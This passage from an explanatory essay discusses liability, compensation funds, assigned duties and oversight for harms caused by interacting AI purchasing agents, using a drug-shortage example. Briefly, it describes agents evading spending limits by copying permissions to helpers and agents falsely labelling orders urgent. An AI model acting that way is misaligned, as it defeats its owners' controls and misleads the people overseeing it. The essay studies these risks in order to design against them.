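| Liability for whoever controls the agent | The firm pays | The company behind the coordinating agent pays first | Nobody controls all five agents |
| Rules modelled on animals | The firm pays as the owner | Each owner answers for its own agent | Each agent is harmless and has a known owner |
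| Developer liability | The firm pays if it developed the agents | The developer of the faulty agent pays, if the victim can identify it | A developer pays only if its rule was behind enough of the orders |
| Compulsory liability insurance | The insurer pays what the firm owes | The insurer pays what its customer owes | Insurers owe nothing, because nobody is liable |
| No-fault compensation fund | The fund pays | The fund pays | The fund pays, if its rules cover shortages |

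**Control.** In 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems, meaning those who control a system's risks and benefit from running it. Srinivasan suggests a variant for chains of agents from different companies, in which courts could presume that the coordinating agent's developer bears primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise. This would work for the financial report in which one agent misread a figure and another put it in the summary. The reader could sue the coordinator's developer, which is better placed to find out who made the mistake and recover the money from them. The five hospitals' agents have no coordinator. The nearest equivalent is the platform, which controls none of the agents but sets the conditions under which they place orders, so a useful rule about control would have to include it.

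*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes how Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard use medieval English animal law as a model for classifying AI systems. They sort the systems by how dangerous they are and by whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for them. They compare a city's chatbot that gives bad advice to a Pomeranian, and the chatbot's owner must correct its mistakes and compensate people. They compare a system that prioritises emergency patients to a pit bull, which needs closer regulation. Freely copied models with no single owner are like foxes, which people mostly tolerate. Dangerous agents beyond anyone's control are like wolves, which medieval communities tried to eliminate.

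These categories are easy to understand, and they draw attention to ownerless agents, which leave a victim with no one to collect from. But they classify one animal at a time, so each purchasing agent in the shortage would be classed as a Pomeranian that behaved well. Real animal law has a better precedent for groups. In *Arneil v Paterson* (1931), two dogs with different owners attacked sheep together, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held each owner liable for all the damage. That would justify joint liability for agents that take part in the same attack. Applying it to the hospitals would be a stretch, because both dogs had misbehaved and the hospitals' purchasing agents had not.

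**Developers.** Supporters of developer liability argue that developers decide how a model is designed, trained and tested, while victims cannot see any of this. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make the developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The group argues that victims cannot prove negligence when a few companies hold the evidence. It also objects that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller firms that can do little to test or repair a model.

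This works for the shortage if one developer wrote the rule for all five hospitals and so could have prevented the harm alone by capping orders at 20 units. If five developers wrote five different rules, each could truthfully say that its agent would not have caused a shortage by itself. Under strict liability, the patients would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to persuade a court to treat each developer as a cause. A shortage of one drug at a clinic is also unlikely to meet a test of catastrophic harm.

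### Insurance and compensation funds

Most countries require drivers to have liability insurance so that victims do not depend on a careless driver's savings. Lawmakers could require the same of anyone who runs an agent that can spend money or change other people's records. Insurers might then charge more for agents without spending limits, which would give operators a reason to set them. But insurers would have trouble pricing the risk of a defect in a widely used model, because thousands of policyholders could file claims in the same week, whereas car crashes are mostly independent of one another.

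Insurance can also compensate victims when wrongdoers vanish. In Britain, motor insurers finance a bureau that compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. A similar body for AI agents could pay the $40,000 that the two missing buyers owed. As with any liability insurance, though, the patients would have to show that those buyers were at fault. If all five buyers had acted reasonably, their insurers would owe nothing.

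Only a fund that pays without requiring proof of fault would cover the original shortage. The United States has compensated people for some vaccine injuries this way since 1988, with money from a tax on vaccines. Claimants have to connect the injury with the vaccine, but they do not have to prove that anyone was careless. Similarly, the clinic's patients would have to show that agents' orders had used up the stock and that this had left them untreated. The platform's records might be enough to show the first.

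A fund can also pay long before an investigation ends. Eleven days after the 9/11 attacks, Congress created a fund to compensate the victims. It paid about $7 billion and had decided its claims before the 9/11 Commission published its report in 2004. Families who accepted the money had to give up the right to sue the airlines, even though some wanted a court to establish what had gone wrong. A fund for harm by AI agents could avoid this trade-off by paying victims first and then suing anyone at fault to recover the money.

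Each operator's share of the cost could be small if enough operators contributed. If such shortages caused $100,000 of losses a year in a market with 5,000 operators, a levy of $20 each would cover the payments. But a flat levy costs a careful operator as much as a careless one. A per-order charge that rises as stock runs low would give every hospital a reason to order less when its order is most likely to hurt someone else, even if it knows nothing about the other buyers. This charge would be hardest on hospitals whose patients cannot wait, so the fund might have to exempt urgent orders.

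Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report* (2025) calls for more research on combining approaches, and a compensation fund would fit well with ordinary liability. Courts could handle claims against companies that were careless or sold defective agents, while the fund paid for harms that occurred even though everyone acted reasonably. Its founders would have to define those harms narrowly, because agents that compete for the same goods cause losses all the time. A shopper whose agent was a second too late to book a cheap flight, for example, has also lost something through other people's reasonable actions. The fund could begin by covering physical injury and the loss of essential services, which would include the clinic's patients but not the shopper.

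## Assigning duties before harm occurs

A compensation fund would pay the clinic's patients after each shortage, but somebody still has to prevent the next one. The hospitals, the developer and the platform all have decent excuses, partly because nobody had told any of them to keep enough stock for the clinic. If one of them had been assigned that duty, an investigator would know whom to question first.

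### How a duty becomes a reason for blame

In *The Relation Between Forward-Looking and Backward-Looking Responsibility* (2011), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel connects the duties people hold beforehand to the blame they may deserve afterward. If someone has a duty to bring about a result and doesn't, others can reasonably ask why, and the person may deserve blame if they have no good excuse.

Seeing to it that something happens is different from carrying out a task. Van de Poel draws on Robert Goodin, who held that a responsible person must make sure that some process will produce the result, check occasionally that it still works, and step in when it doesn't. The person may leave the work itself to others or to software. A pharmacist whose task is to restock the shelves has finished when the 30 units arrive, but a platform manager who has to keep stock available for urgent orders has a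 continuing duty. A manager who sets up an automatic reserve in January and doesn't look at it again neglects that duty, even if the reserve happens to work all year.

A duty to monitor partly answers Matthias's worry about machines that learn. An operator may be unable to predict what a learning agent will do, but can still check what it has been doing. Ignorance is therefore a poor excuse for someone who was assigned to monitor the agent and had the means to do so.

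### A duty shared by everyone who takes part

The political theorist Iris Marion Young asked who should act when people suffer although almost everyone has followed the rules. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she imagines Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. Flats near her job are too expensive. She buys a car to live further out, and then cannot afford the deposit of three months' rent on a new flat. Sandy may become homeless, although no landlord or letting agent has treated her illegally.

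Under Young's social connection model, people whose actions help to sustain an unjust structure share a responsibility to change it. They are not guilty of anything merely because they take part, and they can usually meet the responsibility only by acting with others. Young applied this to clothes made in sweatshops, where shoppers, retailers and brands all keep the system going. Four considerations help each party to work out what it should do:

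| Consideration | Question | In the shortage example |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Who can influence the structure? | The platform and, if all five agents share a rule, its developer |
| Privilege | Who does well out of it? | Large hospitals that order early and rarely run out |
| Interest | Who most needs it to change? | The clinic and its patients |
| Collective ability | Who already belongs to a group that could act? | Hospitals in a purchasing association |

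The third row is uncomfortable because it gives victims a share of the responsibility. Young thought that victims often understand the harm best and have the strongest reason to keep pressing for change. It would be reasonable to expect the clinic to tell the platform in advance how much it needs, but harsh to expect much more.

In her foreword to the book, Martha Nussbaum objected that the model lets people off too easily. Suppose someone has a duty to help change a structure and does nothing for a year. If responsibility is only forward-looking, that person has the same duty the next year, and nobody may ever blame them for having done nothing.

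Young's account partly answers the objection because it keeps ordinary blame and liability for people who commit identifiable wrongs, such as a factory owner who breaks labour law. She wanted to supplement these, and she feared that blaming everyone else would make them defensive. But this does not answer Nussbaum's point about people who neglect the new duty itself. Van de Poel's account does, because it treats failing to carry out a forward-looking duty as a reason to hold someone to account. On this account, the hospitals may escape blame for the first shortage. But if they learn what happened and one of them refuses even to discuss a shared limit, others can blame that hospital for refusing, though not for the whole of the second shortage.

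The model also has a practical weakness. Young gives no formula for weighing the four considerations, so a hospital could sincerely conclude that the platform should act first while the platform waits for the developer. The duty to form a group that can act, which Collins defends, has the same problem, since each party can wait for another to begin.

### Making someone responsible for the structure

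Thompson would give the duty to named people. He calls this prospective design responsibility, and Thompson describes it as a sequence:

1. Investigators study a past failure and separate individual mistakes from faults in the way the organisation works.
2. Somebody appoints overseers, who must monitor that structure and either change it or recommend changes.
3. If the overseers neglect this job and the organisation fails again, everyone knows whom to blame, even if many other people contributed.

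Thompson concedes the irony of addressing the problem of many hands by adding more hands, but argues that the new ones are different because their duties are precise. Adding oversight to existing managers' job descriptions would not be enough, since they have other goals to meet.

His best example is a plan for an independent board to assign rating agencies, which the US Senate voted for in 2010. The board, made up of investors and others from the industry, would choose an agency to rate each new security backed by assets such as mortgages. The bank issuing the security would still pay for the rating, whether or not it liked the result, but could no longer choose the agency. The board would not check individual ratings, but it would choose agencies for their competence and past performance, so accurate ratings would bring an agency more work. Congress dropped the plan from the final Dodd–Frank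 Act, so it remains untested.

This is vertical oversight, in which one body oversees another. The usual dangers are that the upper body repeats the lower one's work and that each overseer needs an overseer of its own. The board avoids duplication because choosing an agency is a different job from rating a security. Thompson thinks it also avoids an endless chain of overseers, but this is less convincing because somebody would have to appoint the board's members and remove bad ones.

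In horizontal oversight, bodies of equal rank examine the same problem from different positions. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, a citizens' council began advising on Alaska's oil industry, and the Deepwater Horizon commission suggested a similar arrangement for new regulators. People who know enough to regulate drilling often come from the same circles as the drillers, so even honest regulators may see the risks as the industry does. Residents would give more weight to how a spill would affect them. Because equal bodies can disagree and stall, Thompson recommends regular joint meetings and a rule about which body prevails.

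An overseer also needs inside knowledge, which often comes from colleagues who have become friends, so better-informed overseers may find it harder to stay independent. Thompson does not claim to have solved this problem.

### Britain names its responsible bankers

Britain has tested a related idea in its banks for ten years, although it names the banks' own managers rather than outside overseers. Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, made up of MPs and peers, after banks had manipulated Libor, a benchmark interest rate, and sold customers insurance they did not need. The commission's final report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), also looked back at the financial crisis, when the cash that taxpayers had put into rescuing banks peaked at £133 billion.

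The commission found that senior bankers had relied on two defences. Many said they did not know what their staff were doing. Executives had realised that nobody would punish them for what they could not see and "promptly donned the blindfolds". Those who could not claim ignorance said that everyone had taken the decision together. The commission called this the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which the suspects commit the murder together. Regulators could fine a bank but rarely managed to act against anyone who ran it.

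The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards wanted banks to assign each key responsibility to one senior person, who would keep it even after delegating the work or putting the decision to a committee. If a regulator acted successfully against the bank, that person would have to prove that they had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the failure. The government accepted both proposals in HM Treasury's *The Government's response to the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards* (2013). It later dropped the reversed burden of proof before the rule took effect, so regulators still have to prove their case.

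The Senior Managers Regime began in March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. It has these main parts:

- A regulator approves each senior manager before appointment.
- Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities.
- The firm keeps a map that shows how the managers' responsibilities fit together and who reports to whom.
- If the firm breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager responsible for that area if they prove that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

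A hospital could use the same arrangement for its purchasing agents. After a shortage, investigators would ask the named director what limits she had set, whether she had tested the agent and what she did about any warnings. If she had done these things sensibly, she would have a good answer even though the clinic ran short. But the British regime also requires that a rule was broken, and no hospital broke one in the shortage example.

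### Ten years with few penalties

The closest British parallel to poor supervision of an AI agent is a computer failure at the bank TSB. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new system built by a sister company, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial safety, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that the bank supervised the sister company properly. He had relied too much on the company's assurance that it was ready. A hospital director who installed an AI agent because its developer said it was safe might fail the same test.

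Such cases are rare. In a later one, the PRA fined the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank £118,808, partly for failing to take reasonable steps to control the business. JD Supra counted it as the third successful case against a senior manager for breaching the conduct rules, and the second about reasonable steps.

The best-known manager to face a penalty is Jes Staley, former chief executive of Barclays. City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers and markets, fined him £1.8 million and banned him. The case concerned a misleading letter about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. In 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban but reduced the fine to £1.1 million. The case shows that a regulator can punish the head of a large bank for his own conduct, but it has little to do with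 harm caused by many people.

Law firms have worked out the number of investigations, mostly from data that the FCA released on request. Allen & Overy gives the best sense of scale, HSF Kramer gives the yearly figures, and Ashurst gives a more recent count.

| Period | FCA investigations of senior managers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 50 open, in an industry with over 70,000 senior managers | Allen & Overy |
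| 2022 | 12 opened | HSF Kramer |
| 2023 | 11 opened | HSF Kramer |
| January to October 2024 | 1 opened | HSF Kramer |
| A later period | 7 opened, including 3 into chief executives | Ashurst |

In October 2022, about one senior manager in 1,400 was under investigation. Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR* reported that 1.5% of investigations had led to enforcement, though over half were still open at the time. Ben Blackett-Ord, who chaired the consultancy Bovill, thought the regulators were again failing to use their powers. The FCA had pointed out, in answer to an earlier request, that about 48,000 of the firms had joined the regime only in December 2019, so the early totals were bound to be low.

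Few penalties could also mean that managers now take more care, which was the purpose. In a PRA evaluation published in 2020, about 95% of firms said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. But firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this, and nobody has compared them with similar firms outside the regime. The evidence suggests only that naming managers makes it clear whom to question and that it has not made penalties common.

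### Less paperwork, and less information

The government and the regulators now want to halve the burden of the regime while keeping its core. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that most of the 58 responses to a 2025 consultation favoured lighter rules. The main complaint was about certification, a separate scheme that requires firms to check every year that staff below the top level are fit for roles in which they could do serious harm. Several respondents called the certificate a formality, but a small minority said it helped spread a sense of individual accountability below the senior managers.

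Since April 2026, firms have had up to six months to tell regulators about changes to managers' responsibilities, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms*. If the responsibilities change more than once in that time, firms need to send only the latest version. Larger changes to the rules depend on a bill that went to parliament in May.

In October the regulators proposed to end formal certification for about 139,000 people. The FCA expects this and related changes to save firms £229.9 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). Firms could also appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for approval. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports that lawyers have warned about this change, and the FCA accepts that it may have less information and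 fewer ways to prevent harm. The consultation runs until January 2027.

None of this removes a senior manager's duty to take reasonable steps, which is the part of the regime that matters most for AI agents. The six-month allowance would suit agents badly, though, because a company can give an agent new permissions and a new supervisor in an afternoon, and an investigator needs to know who was responsible on the day of the harm. A register of agents' owners should therefore keep every version, with dates, which software could do cheaply.

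### When a named owner has real control

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It is a voluntary guide for organisations that use agents, in four parts:

| Part | What an organisation should do |
|---|---|
| Limit the risks in advance | Choose suitable tasks, and restrict the tools and data each agent can reach |
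| Make humans meaningfully accountable | Divide duties among managers, technical teams, users and outside suppliers, and decide which actions need a person's approval |
| Use technical controls | Test agents before release, introduce them gradually and monitor them afterwards |
| Help users to act responsibly | Tell people what an agent can do and train them to supervise it |

An organisation can easily name an owner who has no meaningful control. Suppose a hospital group makes one pharmacist the owner of 200 agents that each take 50 actions a day. Approving every action, at one minute each, would take about 167 hours a day. The pharmacist would approve most of them unread and would become a "moral crumple zone", a person who is blamed for harm they had little power to prevent.

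An owner has real control of an agent if they can see what it is doing in time to change it, can cut its permissions or switch it off without asking anyone, have enough working hours to supervise all their agents, and can refuse any agent they cannot supervise. If any of these is missing, the duty belongs to whoever decided how many agents to run and how many people to employ. The pharmacist with 200 agents could still control them through spending limits and alerts for unusual orders, but only if the hospital lets the pharmacist set them.

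An agent can get around its owner's limits by delegating. If a hospital allows its agent to order 30 units, and the agent copies that permission to two helpers, the helpers can order 60 units between them. An agent that delegates should have to divide its allowance instead of copying it, and every helper should carry the original owner's name. The owner could also forbid helpers from delegating further, though this would slow work on complicated tasks.

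The developer also needs to name a person responsible for the agents. If all five agents run the same ordering rule, that person can change it for all of them at once, which no hospital director can do.

However, the Singaporean guide addresses one organisation at a time. The clinic would still face a shortage even if all five hospitals followed the guide carefully and every agent had an attentive owner.

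### Evaluators inside the AI companies

In the autumn of 2026, two leading developers began to let outsiders monitor them from inside. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff members had received access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

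In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which all study AI models. Each organisation works on an agreed range of questions and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These evaluators have the inside knowledge that Thompson wants overseers to have. They are less independent than bank examiners, because their access depends on an agreement with the company rather than on the law. The companies also chose their own evaluators, much as banks chose who would rate their securities. A board like the one the Senate proposed could assign evaluators instead, so that developers couldn't choose lenient ones.

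A published warning limits the defenses a company can raise later. If METR reported that a model tends to stockpile scarce goods, neither the model's developer nor a hospital that had read the report could plead ignorance after a shortage. But a developer's evaluators are unlikely to see how several customers' agents affect one another once they are in use.

### Who could have seen the total

Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that ethical frameworks written for single models cannot govern what connected agents do together. The shortage example bears this out, because each party had a different piece of the picture:

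| Party | What it could see before the clinic ordered | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital | Its own order and its own patients' needs | Order less, or later |
| The developer | The shared rule, and the orders only if the agents reported them back | Lower the rule's limit for every customer |
| The distributor | Its stock and its sales | Keep a reserve |
| The platform | Every order placed through it | Show a running total, or hold orders back |
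| The clinic | Its own need for 80 units | Announce that need in advance |
| A health authority | Nothing, unless it asked for reports | Decide which patients come first |

The platform had the best view of the market, but current orders and stock would not have been enough to reveal the shortage. Before the clinic ordered, the platform would have seen orders for 150 units and a stock of 180, which looks healthy. The safe limit was 100, because the clinic would need 80 of those units. Whoever monitors the total therefore also needs a forecast of demand. The platform could have made one from the clinic's past orders, if the clinic usually bought about 80 units a month, or the clinic could have told the platform how many units it expected to need.

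A second platform would make the combined total harder to detect. If three hospitals ordered through one platform and two through the other, the first would handle orders for 90 units and the second for 60, so neither total would exceed 100. The distributor would still receive orders for all 150, but if the hospitals bought from several distributors supplied by one manufacturer, only the manufacturer or a health authority could add up all the orders.

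### The power to halt

Seeing a dangerous total helps little if nobody can stop the orders. Medsker and Virmani point out that autonomous systems act faster than people can intervene, so the first response has to be automatic, as it is on stock exchanges. The platform could hold any order that would leave less than the clinic's expected 80 units. If the hospitals order in turn, the first three get their 90 units and the platform holds the fourth order. A person then has to decide who gets the ten units that are still safe to release.

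That rule protects the clinic but rewards whoever ordered first. The platform could treat the hospitals more equally by asking the agents why they want the drug. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) consider how software agents could take part in accountability. They adopt a three-phase process in which one party gives an account, a second party questions it, and the second party then reaches a judgement. Suppose each purchasing agent replies that ten of its 30 units are for patients this week and the other 20 are for stock. The platform could release 50 units immediately, keep 80 for the clinic and share out the remaining 50 later.

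An agent might learn to call every order urgent, so somebody would have to compare its answers with the hospital's records. The operator should bear the penalty for a false answer, since the operator can retrain or replace the agent. Cranefield and Oren say that an agent that may have to account for its actions must decide in advance what information to keep, and a platform could make this a condition of access.

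A halt can also do harm. If the platform wrongly holds an order for a patient who needs the drug that night, the delay may be worse than the shortage the halt was meant to prevent. The person with the power to halt should therefore be on call, be able to release urgent orders within minutes, and have to explain failures to halt as well as mistaken halts. If they had to explain only one kind of mistake, their safest course would be to stop everything at the first sign of trouble or never to halt at all.

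A platform that earns a fee on every sale also has a reason not to halt. Thompson found the same conflict in the agency that both promoted and regulated oil drilling. His two kinds of oversight suggest how to handle it. A health authority could set standards for the platform's forecasts and reserves and check whether the platform met them, without reviewing individual orders. A council of clinics and patients could report shortages that did not appear in the platform's figures.

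The authority would need power over every platform and distributor that sells the drug, or hospitals and their agents could move to one it did not cover. Medicines are an easier case than most, because governments already regulate their supply. In other cases, agents' effects spread from one field to another. If trading agents react to false posts by publishing agents, for example, a financial regulator and a media regulator might each expect the other to act. Governments would have to decide beforehand which regulator can order the first halt.
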